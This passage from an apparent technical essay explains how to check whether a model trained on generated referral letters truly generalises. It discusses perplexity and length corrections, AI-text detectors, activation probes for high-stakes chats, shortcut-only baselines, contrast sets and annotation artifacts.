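The engineer then compares each clinician's letter with the fresh generated sample, looking for outliers in both directions. Suppose the fresh letters average 2.0 bits per token, and 95 percent of them lie between 1.7 and 2.3. A clinician's letter at 3.1 bits is more surprising than the generator's usual output. One at 1.3 bits is more predictable than that output, and may repeat a published case that the language model has memorized.

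A few surprising tokens hardly change the average in a long letter, so it can still hide a late mention of the alarming symptom. The engineer can plot the surprise token by token and have a clinician read the passages where it peaks. The clinician can then pick out relevant peaks, such as one at "weight loss" in the last sentence, and ignore those caused by details like an unusual surname.

### Correcting for length and topic

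The score is an average over tokens, so it varies more for short letters. If the surprise of single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits and the tokens are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.42 bits for a letter of 50 tokens and 0.17 bits for one of 300. If the generator's average is 2.0 bits, a letter that averages 2.6 is 1.4 standard errors above it at 50 tokens and 3.5 at 300.

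Second, the opening of a letter is harder to predict than the rest. If the first 20 tokens average 5 bits each and later tokens average 2, a 50-token letter averages 3.2 bits per token and a 300-token letter averages 2.2. Since clinicians tend to write shorter letters, theirs would look more surprising even if every sentence could have come from the generator. The engineer can prevent this by comparing letters of similar length.

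Topic can mislead her too. A letter about a rare disease contains rare drug names, to which the generator assigns low probability whoever wrote the letter. She can have the generator write new letters from the profiles extracted from the clinicians' letters, so that both sets cover the same patients. This helps her compare style, but it removes any difference in which patients the two sets describe, so she should count the topics separately.

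Another solution is to take into account how surprising each token was bound to be. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, describe one of the main methods for this, Fast-DetectGPT, which is a faster variant of an earlier detector called DetectGPT. At each position, it compares the log-probability of the actual token with the average log-probability, m_t, of the tokens that the model would produce there itself. With v_t for the variance of those log-probabilities,

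score = Σ_t (log q(x_t) − m_t) / √(Σ_t v_t)

In the earlier example, the model continues "She has had chest pain for three" with "days" (0.50), "weeks" (0.30), "months" (0.12), "hours" (0.05) or something else (0.03). If the last 3 percent belongs to a single token, the average surprise of the model's own choices is 1.76 bits. "Hours" has a surprise of 4.32 bits, which is 2.6 above that average, so it lowers the score. Now suppose the next word is a drug name and the model assigns equal probability to 100 names. Each name has a surprise of 6.64 bits, which is also the average, so the difference is zero and the drug name no longer lowers the letter's score.

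If the scoring model also generated the text by sampling from its full probability distribution, scores should average about zero. Human text usually scores lower. Zhou and colleagues prove that generated text scores at least as high as human text on average when the temperature is close to zero, but note that log-probabilities become less reliable at high temperatures. AdaDetectGPT refines the method by first transforming the log-probabilities with a function learned from examples. Truncated sampling would shift the average, so the engineer should again use the scores of the fresh generated letters as her standard instead of the theoretical average.

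### When the interface gives no probabilities

Many companies let customers prompt a model but don't report the probability of text the customer supplies. The engineer could estimate the probability of each word by giving the generator the letter up to that word, asking for the next word 100 times and counting how often the clinician's word appears. If it never does, she learns only that its probability is below about 3 percent. Testing every word of 200 letters, each 150 words long, would take 3 million requests, so she could realistically do this only at a few important places, such as the first mention of the alarming symptom.

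A more practical option is to score both sets with an open model, preferably one related to the generator's. If the clinicians' letters and the fresh generated letters get clearly different scores, the sets differ. But the open model's scores don't measure how probable a letter is under the generator, and it may miss patterns that only the generator's model produces. The engineer can test the open model on letters of known origin. If its scores don't separate those by origin, finding no difference between the two sets means very little, and she would do better to rely on the classifier and the overlap checks.

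### Clinicians who draft letters with a chatbot

All of these questions concern the hospital's own generator, so they can miss a letter that a clinician drafted with a different chatbot.

Experts do use such tools. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8 percent of the 2024 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were AI-assisted. They also cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, an index of medical research. If the hospital's clinicians used chatbots at the rate of the ICLR reviewers, about 32 of the 200 letters would be affected. But neither group was paid to write test cases, and improving the English of an abstract is different from inventing a patient. The figures are also two years old, and I suspect usage has risen since.

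The hospital could run the letters through a text detector, which estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Zhou and colleagues trained one that can be used without specifying which language model to look for. Its human-written examples come from eight fields, including medicine, and from data sets written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The user chooses how often the detector may wrongly flag human text, with 5 percent as the default. They report that its error rate on human text stays within the chosen limit and that it is more accurate than existing detectors.

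Even if the limit holds for referral letters, a flag doesn't prove that a chatbot drafted the letter. Suppose a chatbot drafted 30 of the 200 letters and the detector catches 80 percent of such letters. It would flag 24 of them and about 8 or 9 of the other 170, so about a quarter of the flagged letters would be by honest clinicians. If a chatbot drafted only 5 letters, the detector would flag 4 of them and about 10 others, so most of the flagged letters would be by honest clinicians.

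The limit may also fail for letters that differ from the human text used to set it. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model RoBERTa to detect machine-written text, using each of four collections in turn, and tested each resulting detector on all four. The collections were IntelLabs (peer reviews), FAID (academic writing), and MAGE and MIRAGE (both several kinds of text). The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts.

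| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

A detector that was almost perfect on peer reviews missed nearly all the machine-written texts in MAGE. In a further test, Shen and colleagues trained the detector without one subject area of MAGE, then tested it on that area. It often labeled human texts as machine-written, with near certainty. Referral letters, with their abbreviations and stock phrases, could easily cause the same error, so the hospital shouldn't treat a high-confidence verdict as more trustworthy than a low-confidence one.

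On texts from an area that wasn't in FAID's training data, a little extra training on labeled examples from that area raised accuracy from 72.7 to 91.5 percent. The hospital could use the 50 letters from the supervised session as human examples and have several common chatbots write letters as machine examples. Some of the chatbot letters should be rewritten versions of a clinician's notes, because a detector whose machine examples were all written entirely by chatbots may miss letters that combine human and chatbot writing.

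Preventing the problem would be more reliable. The clinicians could write all 200 letters in supervised sessions, or in an editor that records changes, where a pasted draft would show up as a single large insertion. The hospital can also ask them what they used a chatbot for, and promise not to penalize honest answers. If a clinician invented the patient and a chatbot only corrected the spelling, the letter is probably still a good test case. If the symptoms and their order came from the chatbot, the letter is a case from another generator, and a clinician should write a new one.

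## One published check in detail: probes trained on synthetic conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) faced much the same problem as the invented hospital. They trained chatbot monitors on text written by GPT-4o, tested them on text from other sources, and measured how much the two sets of text differed.

The monitors are *activation probes*, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the thousands of numbers the model computes for each token as it processes a conversation. Running a probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway to reply. The probes in this study use activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect *high-stakes* conversations, those in which the model's output could have serious consequences in the real world.

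### The training and test sets

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on particular words to convey the stakes. They therefore had it first invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on the same topic and with the same kinds of people. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation in a given tone, length, language and style. It also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages it rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. Finally, they trained a classifier on word counts and removed messages containing the words it depended on most.

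This left about 8,000 messages. The researchers report that word counts predict the labels of their training data with 88.9 percent accuracy. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, and words such as "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes.

The test conversations came from six datasets that other people had collected for other purposes. None consists of cases that experts wrote to test the probes, though two contain medical reports and conversations between doctors and patients. The researchers took a random sample from each dataset, had GPT-4o rate the stakes, discarded the ambiguous conversations and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones, leaving 6,461 test conversations. They also wrote about 100 difficult prompts.

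McKenzie and colleagues call the six datasets out-of-distribution "by definition", because they come from the internet and not from a model. But ToolACE, a dataset about language models that use software tools, is synthetic, and Anthropic HH-RLHF contains chats between people and a language model, so a model wrote half of each exchange. Both datasets come from a different generator than the training messages, but results on them don't show how the probes handle purely human writing.

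### Testing the measures of shift

McKenzie and colleagues report three measures of how far each dataset lies from the training data. They also report these measures for synthetic messages kept out of training, which serve the same purpose as the hospital's fresh generated sample.

| Test set | Contents | Mean length in tokens | Word divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic | Messages by GPT-4o | 98.7 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
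| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with a language model | 275.7 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 784.5 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 327.9 | 2.50 | 6.03 |
| ToolACE | Use of software tools | 804.1 | 2.11 | 7.05 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 169.7 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 22.8 | 0.82 | 14.98 |

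The word divergence is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between two lists of token frequencies, limited to the 5,000 most frequent tokens. If P(w) is the share of token w in the test set and Q(w) its share in the training data,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log( P(w) / Q(w) )

The divergence is zero if the frequencies are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 1.77 means that a typical token in the chats is about six times as frequent there as in the training data (e^1.77 ≈ 5.9). For the held-out synthetic messages, the factor is only 1.02.

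The outside datasets clearly use different words, but we can't conclude from the divergence that this is because people wrote them. ToolACE has the second-highest divergence, 2.11, even though it is synthetic. Its conversations include lists of software functions, which rarely appear in everyday messages, so the divergence reflects subject and format as well as authorship.

More than a quarter of the 1.77 divergence could also come from the mix of languages. GPT-4o wrote only 61 percent of the training messages in English and the rest in Hindi, German and French, while the chats in HH-RLHF are in English. Even if GPT-4o's English had matched the chats exactly, every English word would be only about 0.61 times as frequent in the training data, and the divergence would be −ln 0.61, or about 0.5.

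McKenzie and colleagues also report no baseline for human text, such as the divergence between the medical reports and the social media posts. Those two may differ from each other as much as either differs from GPT-4o's messages, in which case a divergence of 1.8 would be normal for any two collections on different subjects.

The mean lengths range from 22.8 to 804.1 tokens, compared with 98.7 for the synthetic messages. The Aya prompts aren't unusually short for this generator, because McKenzie and colleagues asked for messages of about 20 words in 2,940 of the 8,000 cases, more than for any other length. The medical reports and the ToolACE conversations are longer than nearly everything in training, since the longest messages the researchers requested were about 200 words. But the extra length is probably irrelevant, because probes trained on synthetic messages of one length were about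 as accurate on other lengths.

Four datasets have lower perplexity than the synthetic messages, and two have higher. A dataset can be unusual in either direction, but length probably explains much of the pattern here, since short texts tend to have higher perplexity. The three sets with the shortest texts (Aya, the synthetic messages and Mental Health) are also the three with the highest perplexity. McKenzie and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-3.3-70B, so the figures don't measure how likely GPT-4o would be to write any of these texts.

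The three measures leave little doubt that the datasets differ from the training messages, which is also clear from reading a few tool-use conversations. But because the measures describe whole datasets, they can't identify which of the 6,461 conversations are unlike anything in training. A classifier two-sample test or nearest-neighbour comparison might have done so, but the researchers ran neither.

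### How well the probes did

The probe's AUC averaged about 0.916 over the six outside datasets, compared with over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. The probe therefore ranked a random low-stakes conversation above a random high-stakes one about 8 percent of the time on the outside datasets, and less than 1 percent of the time on synthetic messages.

Four of the six datasets influenced the design process. The researchers set aside development splits of these four, which shared no conversations with the test splits, and used them to choose the main probe design and the prompts for the language models they compared it with. I doubt this inflated the result much, because they had only six probe designs to choose from, and one they hadn't picked did slightly better on the test splits. Still, the two datasets without development splits, Aya and Mental Health, are the cleaner test, and their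 results were mixed. On Aya, the probes beat every rival monitor except Llama-3.3-70B itself. On Mental Health, they did worse than nearly all of the rivals, and the researchers don't know why.

A lower score on outside data may mean only that the conversations are harder. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes further on labelled conversations from the development splits. With 32 examples the mean AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and with 256 it passed 0.97. Most of the drop therefore came from gaps in the synthetic training data, not from the difficulty of the conversations.

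McKenzie and colleagues also tested directly whether the probe was taking a shortcut by relying on word cues. They trained a classifier on the same synthetic messages using only weighted word counts, and it did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets. A probe that had only learned which words go with high stakes should have done about as badly. This result is better evidence about what the probe learned than any measure of distance between texts. But it covers only one family of shortcuts, and the probe may still use word cues some of the time.

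The hand-written prompts suggest that this one does. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". That word was among the strongest signs of high stakes in the training data, so the filter apparently didn't remove the artifact completely. Llama-3.3-70B may also associate the word with danger independently of the probe's training data. Either way, a prompt written to test for a particular failure exposed a weakness that an average over thousands of existing conversations could not.

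The size of the drop in AUC is a poor guide to how far a test set lies from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on part of the same synthetic data, but with activations from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes reached an AUC of 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages and at most 0.774 on the HH-RLHF chats, where McKenzie and colleagues had reported 0.95. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap. It is probably only part of the explanation, because when McKenzie and colleagues tried the same small model, their mean AUC fell only from 0.916 to 0.887. The texts and their word divergence were essentially the same in both studies, yet AUC dropped by about 0.04 in one and over 0.2 in the other.

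### GPT-4o labelled both sides

The most serious gap in this test is that GPT-4o decided which conversations were high-stakes in both the training and test data. Suppose it overrates the stakes whenever a conversation mentions a child. The probe would learn the same bias from the training labels and be marked correct for it in testing, even on a medical report that GPT-4o could never have written. Word divergence, length and perplexity can't reveal this problem because they don't depend on the labels.

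McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". They cite a manual check in which the main contributors labelled 20 conversations from each dataset, and two people read each one. The labellers agreed with GPT-4o 86.7 percent of the time and with each other 77.6 percent of the time. Agreement was highest on the medical reports (93.2 percent with GPT-4o) and lowest on Aya (75.0 percent with GPT-4o and 58.3 percent with each other), where judging the stakes often requires knowledge of a particular culture.

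It may seem odd that people agreed more with GPT-4o than with each other, but this is what scattered individual disagreements would produce. If two people each depart from GPT-4o's label 13.3 percent of the time, independently of each other, they will agree with each other in

0.867² + 0.133² ≈ 0.77

of cases, which is close to the 77.6 percent observed. If GPT-4o had a bias that both people noticed, they would depart from its labels on the same conversations and so agree with each other more often. The figures are therefore some evidence against a large bias of this kind. They are weak evidence, because the margin of error on the 77.6 percent is 14 points.

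The check has two other limits. The researchers had already discarded every conversation that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so only the easy ones were left to judge. The researchers also did the labelling themselves, and a clinician might well disagree with them about which medical reports are high-stakes.

They also argue that GPT-4o's ratings correlate with dangerous behavior that others had identified independently. But in their own results for deception, the ratings rose with deception in some datasets, fell with it in another and showed no clear relation in two others. The researchers call the picture very unclear.

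Results from other language models are more reassuring. DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the test conversations from a prompt alone, with no training on the synthetic messages, and their AUCs against GPT-4o's labels were 0.958 and 0.960. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) replaced GPT-4o with four other language models as writers of the training conversations, and the probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B. On four of the six datasets, with GPT-4o's labels unchanged, the mean AUC was between 0.926 and 0.948 when the writers' prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test.

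Other language models evidently share GPT-4o's interpretation of high stakes, but they could also share its mistakes, and they don't accept all of its labels. When Claude Opus 5 audited contested ToolACE conversations for Checkervarty, it rejected about a fifth of the labels. Only labels from people who know the subject could show whether the shared interpretation is right.

### How far one kind of conversation prepares a probe for others

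Checkervarty mainly asked how many synthetic conversations a probe needs. The answer depended largely on how much a probe can learn about one kind of conversation from examples of other kinds. The study compares probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that would harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept has four to six test sets, each covering one kind of conversation, such as doctor–patient dialogues or tool use.

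For each kind, Checkervarty trained probes on three sets of generated conversations: that kind alone, all kinds together, and all kinds except that one. In each case, the AUC rises as the training set grows. The share of the full set's gain that remains without the tested kind shows how well the other kinds substitute for it. Checkervarty then repeated the experiment with real conversations. Checkervarty also measured the transfer AUC by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. The table gives the medians.

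| Concept | Gain from other kinds, generated | Gain from other kinds, real | Transfer AUC, generated | Transfer AUC, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 67% | 51% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For all three concepts, probes trained on generated conversations of only the right kind typically reached half of their eventual gain after 7 to 11 examples. When the training set mixed all kinds, they needed about 8 examples for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for following instructions.

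Instructions are different because a chatbot can fail to follow one in several ways, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document it was told to use, or answering the previous question again. A probe can recognize a refusal from a phrase like "I can't help with that", but that phrase doesn't help it spot a contradiction. A probe trained on real refusals was close to guessing on every other kind of failure.

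Distance between the kinds doesn't explain the result. For each kind, Checkervarty computed the direction in activation space from the average negative example to the average positive one. These directions differed from one another about as much for high-stakes situations as for following instructions, even though transfer was far better for high-stakes situations. Word divergence doesn't explain the result either. MTS Dialog has the highest divergence from GPT-4o's messages, 2.50, yet probes trained on Checkervarty's generated data learned to handle it at least as well from the other kinds as from the full set. For ToolACE, where the divergence is 2.11, training on the other kinds gave only 68 percent of the gain.

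How much a difference in kind matters therefore depends on the concept the model has to learn. McKenzie and colleagues chose a concept for which unfamiliar kinds of conversation are only fairly challenging, so their good results on medical reports and chats don't show that a probe for instruction-following would still work after a similar shift. The evidence for this ordering of concepts is still thin, because Checkervarty tested only three and the estimates for single kinds of conversation are imprecise. The hospital shouldn't assume that urgency behaves like high stakes just because the two ideas sound alike.

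The engineer can run a version of this experiment before any clinician writes a letter. She trains the model on generated letters about every complaint except chest pain, then tests it on generated letters about chest pain. If accuracy falls sharply, complaints that the generator never covers are likely to cause errors, and the clinicians should write plenty of letters about them.

If accuracy holds up, the engineer has learned less than it seems, because Model B would pass this test too. Its first-sentence rule works on nearly all generated letters, whatever the complaint. The same problem may have affected Checkervarty's figures. For all three concepts, transfer was better between generated kinds than between real ones, which shared artifacts would explain, though generated conversations may simply be clearer examples. The engineer should therefore repeat the test on the clinicians' letters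 about chest pain once she has them, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a version trained on all the complaints.

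## What passing the checks shows about a model's judgment

Suppose the clinicians' 200 letters pass every check, and the hospital's trained model then judges 190 of them correctly. The hospital would like to conclude that the model weighs symptoms much as a clinician does. Its argument needs six premises:

1. The expert-written cases differ from the generated ones.
2. They differ in the features that a shortcut would use.
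3. The shortcut doesn't predict the right answers on the expert-written cases.
4. The experts' answers are sound and don't depend on the generator.
5. The cases belong to the task that the hospital wants the model to do.
6. The model hasn't met the cases elsewhere.

If all six premises are true, the high score is good evidence that the model has the intended judgment. But the classifiers, distances, overlap counts and self-recognition questions compare only the texts of the cases, not their right answers, so they mainly support the first premise and part of the second.

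| Premise | Support from the checks | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cases differ | Strong | Letters by enough different clinicians |
| 2. They differ in the features a shortcut would use | Partial | A list of suspected shortcuts |
| 3. The shortcut doesn't predict the answers | Almost none | The score of a model that uses only the shortcut |
| 4. The answers are sound and independent | None | Answers from a second clinician |
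| 5. The cases belong to the task | None | Clinicians' opinions of the cases and their own scores on them |
| 6. The model hasn't met the cases | Very little | New, unpublished cases and the model's score before training |

### Perfect separation with a working shortcut

The first premise is the easiest to establish if the engineer has removed irrelevant differences in style and the clinicians didn't draft their letters with a chatbot. But even if a classifier perfectly separates the expert-written cases from the synthetic ones, the engineer learns little about the errors a model will make. Odunlami and colleagues trained a network that could almost always tell their real photographs from the synthetic counterparts. Yet the normally trained networks did far better on the real photographs than the classifier with inverted labels.

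Their toy problem shows why. When they moved the synthetic points across the line that divides the two classes, the error on real points rose to the level of guessing. When they moved the synthetic points along the line instead, the typical error stayed well below that level, even after the synthetic and real points no longer overlapped (a total variation distance of 1).

A shortcut can work equally well on generated letters and clinicians' letters even when the two sets can be told apart perfectly. Suppose every clinician's letter contains an abbreviation such as "Hx" for history, and no generated letter does. In both sets, 80 percent of urgent letters are longer than 200 words and 80 percent of routine letters are shorter, because an urgent case takes more explaining. Model C calls every long letter urgent and every short letter routine, so its accuracy is 80 percent on both sets. The hospital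 could easily mistake this for a sign that the model has learned something about urgency that carries over to new writers.

Further differences between the sets wouldn't expose Model C. It would still score 80 percent if the clinicians wrote about other diseases in other sentence patterns, as long as urgent letters were usually longer. A rule based on length is a shortcut even though length comes from the task here and so isn't an artifact. Model C is wrong about every short urgent letter, including any like the one-line letter about painless jaundice.

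The second premise is meant to exclude such cases, but a test set that exposes one shortcut may miss another. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were larger and appeared only at the top right or bottom left, while the moons appeared only in the other two corners. A network could therefore use shape, location or the number of white pixels to tell them apart. Test pictures with objects of random size would defeat a rule that counts white pixels, but not a rule based on location. This network had learned to use location, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects.

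Many published test sets seem to have the same weakness. On popular benchmarks for unfamiliar data, models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data, which is odd if they rely on unstable shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks don't change the shortcuts in a way that would hurt a model, and they found the pattern in most of the leading data sets they audited. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of WILDS-FMOW, a satellite image data set whose test images date from several years after the training images but don't reverse the misleading correlations from training.

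To check the second premise, the engineer can list the features she suspects are shortcuts and compare each one between the two sets. She can find candidates in the overlap checks and among the classifier's most important features.

### Scoring a model that knows only the shortcut

She can test the third premise directly by training a second model on the generated letters, with access only to the suspected shortcut, and scoring it on the clinicians' letters. A model that used only length would score 80 percent. One that used only the first-sentence rule would classify 167 of the 200 letters in the earlier example correctly, or 84 percent. The second premise is true for the 60 letters that mention the alarming symptom late, but the shortcut still predicts most of the answers because the other 140 letters follow the generator's pattern.

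A score near 84 percent would therefore be no evidence that the hospital's model has learned more than the first-sentence rule. Getting 190 letters right would be evidence, because a model that misses only ten must be right about at least 23 of the 33 letters that the rule gets wrong. Guessing would do that well on those 33 less than 2 percent of the time.

Ideally, the shortcut-only model would score 50 percent or less. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), ordinary training on data with an extremely strong artificial correlation produced a model that relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance on test data where it was reversed. The clinicians could aim for 50 percent on the first-sentence rule by opening half of the urgent letters and half of the routine ones with a new symptom, but their set would then no longer reflect how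 real letters open.

This test covers only the shortcuts that the engineer has thought of. A broader version hides information that is needed to judge the case. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid online workers wrote the second sentences in SNLI, a well-known data set for this task. Proebsting and Poliak had three language models write second sentences from the same instructions. They trained BERT classifiers that saw only the second sentence, so any accuracy above a third had to come from shortcuts.

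| Writer of the training sentences | Accuracy on the same writer's sentences | Accuracy on human sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 65% |
| Llama 2 | 91% | 58% |
| Mistral | 86% | 51% |
| Human workers | 72% | 72% |

The classifiers did much worse on human sentences, but still far better than chance. A model that was given both sentences, trained on GPT-4's data and scored 65 percent on the human data might therefore never have used the first sentence. A check for shared wording would not have revealed this, because when GPT-4 and a worker wrote for the same first sentence and the same answer, only about 20 percent of their words overlapped on average.

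GPT-4's shortcuts were often crude. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. But the workers and the language models shared some strategies, such as using general words like "person" when writing a sentence that follows from the first. A classifier trained on the workers' sentences did better on GPT-4's (88 percent) than on the workers' own. The shared instructions may explain some of this, and GPT-4 may have seen SNLI during its original training. The hospital can lower the risk of similar overlap by giving its clinicians instructions that differ from the generator's prompt.

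The word-count baseline that McKenzie and colleagues trained was another test of this kind. For the referral letters, the engineer could delete all symptoms and findings before training the shortcut-only model. If the model still predicts urgency in the clinicians' letters, she should find out why. The reason may be legitimate, such as the patient's age.

### Diagnostic letters that fail the checks

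The first two premises matter for shortcuts only because they make the third more likely. A letter can satisfy the third premise and fail the other two. Suppose the generator writes an urgent letter of about 150 words that begins with "chest pain for three weeks, now coming on at rest". A clinician replaces "now coming on at rest" with "only when he presses on his ribs", leaves the rest unchanged, and marks the letter as routine. More than 90 percent of the edited letter's 5-grams still match the original. It would lie very close to the original in embedding space, and a classifier would probably attribute it to the generator. Yet the first-sentence rule would wrongly classify it as urgent.

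Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend making test cases this way. An expert takes a case from an ordinary test set and makes small changes that usually reverse the right answer but preserve the wording and grammar that a shortcut might use. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two cases, a *contrast set* for case x is a sample of cases x′ for which

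d(x, x′) < ε

for some small ε. In practice, the researchers let experts judge what counts as a small change. A model is *consistent* on a contrast set if it gets every case in the set right.

When an original letter is paired with an edited letter that has the opposite answer, any rule that uses only the unchanged text gives both letters the same answer, so it is right about exactly one of them. Over all such pairs, its accuracy is 50 percent and its consistency, the share of pairs with both answers right, is zero. Guessing gives a consistency of 25 percent. The engineer doesn't need to know what the rule is, which is an advantage over testing a list of suspected shortcuts.

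Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets, and the models they tested did worse on the edited cases for all ten. For four of the data sets, team members who hadn't written the edits answered a sample of the cases.

| Data set | Model, original cases | Model, edited cases | People, original cases | People, edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
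| PERSPECTRUM (arguments about a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a cause to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models' scores fell by more than people's in all four, so the edited cases weren't simply harder. But on Quoref, people's scores fell by almost half as much as the model's, so difficulty probably explains part of the model's drop. These models are from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the reasoning about unchanged text doesn't depend on the model.

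Most edits took one to three minutes. At that rate, clinicians could edit 200 letters in three to ten hours, though letters may take more time because they are longer than many of these texts. Clinicians should start from generated letters that the model hasn't trained on, and they shouldn't see the model's answers while they edit, because seeing them would tailor the cases to one model's mistakes.

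Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model lacks the judgment, but passing doesn't prove that the model has it, because nobody can write every possible edit. A model may also pass by recognizing a pattern in the edits, such as the phrase "only when" if clinicians often add it to make a letter routine. Because every edited letter stays close to a generated one, contrast sets don't test the kinds of letters that the generator never writes, such as letters about unexplained weight loss. To test those, the hospital needs letters that clinicians wrote from scratch.

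### Regularities in the experts' own writing

Human writers leave patterns too, and these can undermine the third premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) introduced the name *annotation artifacts* for patterns that arise when workers write examples on request. A simple classifier given only the second sentence of each SNLI pair did far better than always choosing the most common answer.

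Medical training doesn't prevent this. In MedNLI, physicians read a passage from a patient's record and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the data set, reports that a classifier scored 61.9 out of 100 at telling these apart without access to the patient's record. The same kind of classifier scored 67.0 on SNLI and 53.9 on MultiNLI, where online workers wrote the statements.

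Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, got a similar score of 62.6, compared with 33.3 for guessing, and identified some of the physicians' habits. To write a false statement, the physicians often denied a condition in the record or reported that something was normal. Of the statements that fitted this pattern, 83.8 percent were false. True statements often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. A statement's length didn't help predict its label in MedNLI, although it does in SNLI, so the engineer can't assume that a shortcut in one collection exists in another. Herlihy and Rudinger suggest that busy experts have good reason to write inferences that are correct but trivial.

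A clinician who has to write ten routine referral letters in an afternoon may fill them with normal findings. If the generator does the same, a model that has learned "normal findings mean routine" will do well on both the generated and the clinician-written letters. If only the clinicians have the habit, the model can't have learned that rule from the generated letters, though it might have learned it in earlier training. One remedy is to have a clinician write the case without a target answer and let colleagues decide whether it is urgent.

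Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe a way to search for patterns that nobody has named. They divide a test set of questions about pictures or videos into five parts, train a language model on the questions and answers from four parts without the images, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been scored, then compare the result with the model's score before training. The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. In VSI-Bench, for example, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions.

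The engineer could do this with the clinicians' letters after deleting the symptoms. But she would have only 160 letters for training in each round, compared with 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, so she might easily miss a pattern. The result would also describe patterns that a model could learn from the clinicians' letters, but the hospital's model learned from the generated ones. The shortcut-only model trained on generated letters is therefore a more relevant test of the third premise.

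Individual writers also differ. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three data sets in which a few people had written most of the examples. On OpenBookQA, BERT's accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower when the test examples came from five writers absent from the training data than when the researchers split the examples at random. On the other two data sets, accuracy fell in only about half of the comparisons.

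The hospital's model hasn't trained on any clinician's letters, so it can't have learned their habits in this way. The hospital should still report accuracy for each clinician, because one may write much easier letters than another. If it later trains the model on some clinicians' letters, it should test the model on letters by other clinicians.

### Whether the answers can be trusted

The text comparisons can't support the fourth premise. If ten of the clinicians' 200 answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent, and a model that makes the same ten mistakes scores 100. Expert-written sets aren't always carefully checked. MedNLI, for example, had only one physician's answer for each example because time and money were short.

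Proebsting and Poliak labelled 300 examples from each writer by hand. They agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's answers, 92.7 percent of the human workers' and 77.0 percent of those from PaLM 2, an older Google model, which they then excluded. The hospital can make the same comparison by having a second clinician label the cases without seeing the first clinician's answers or the generator's.

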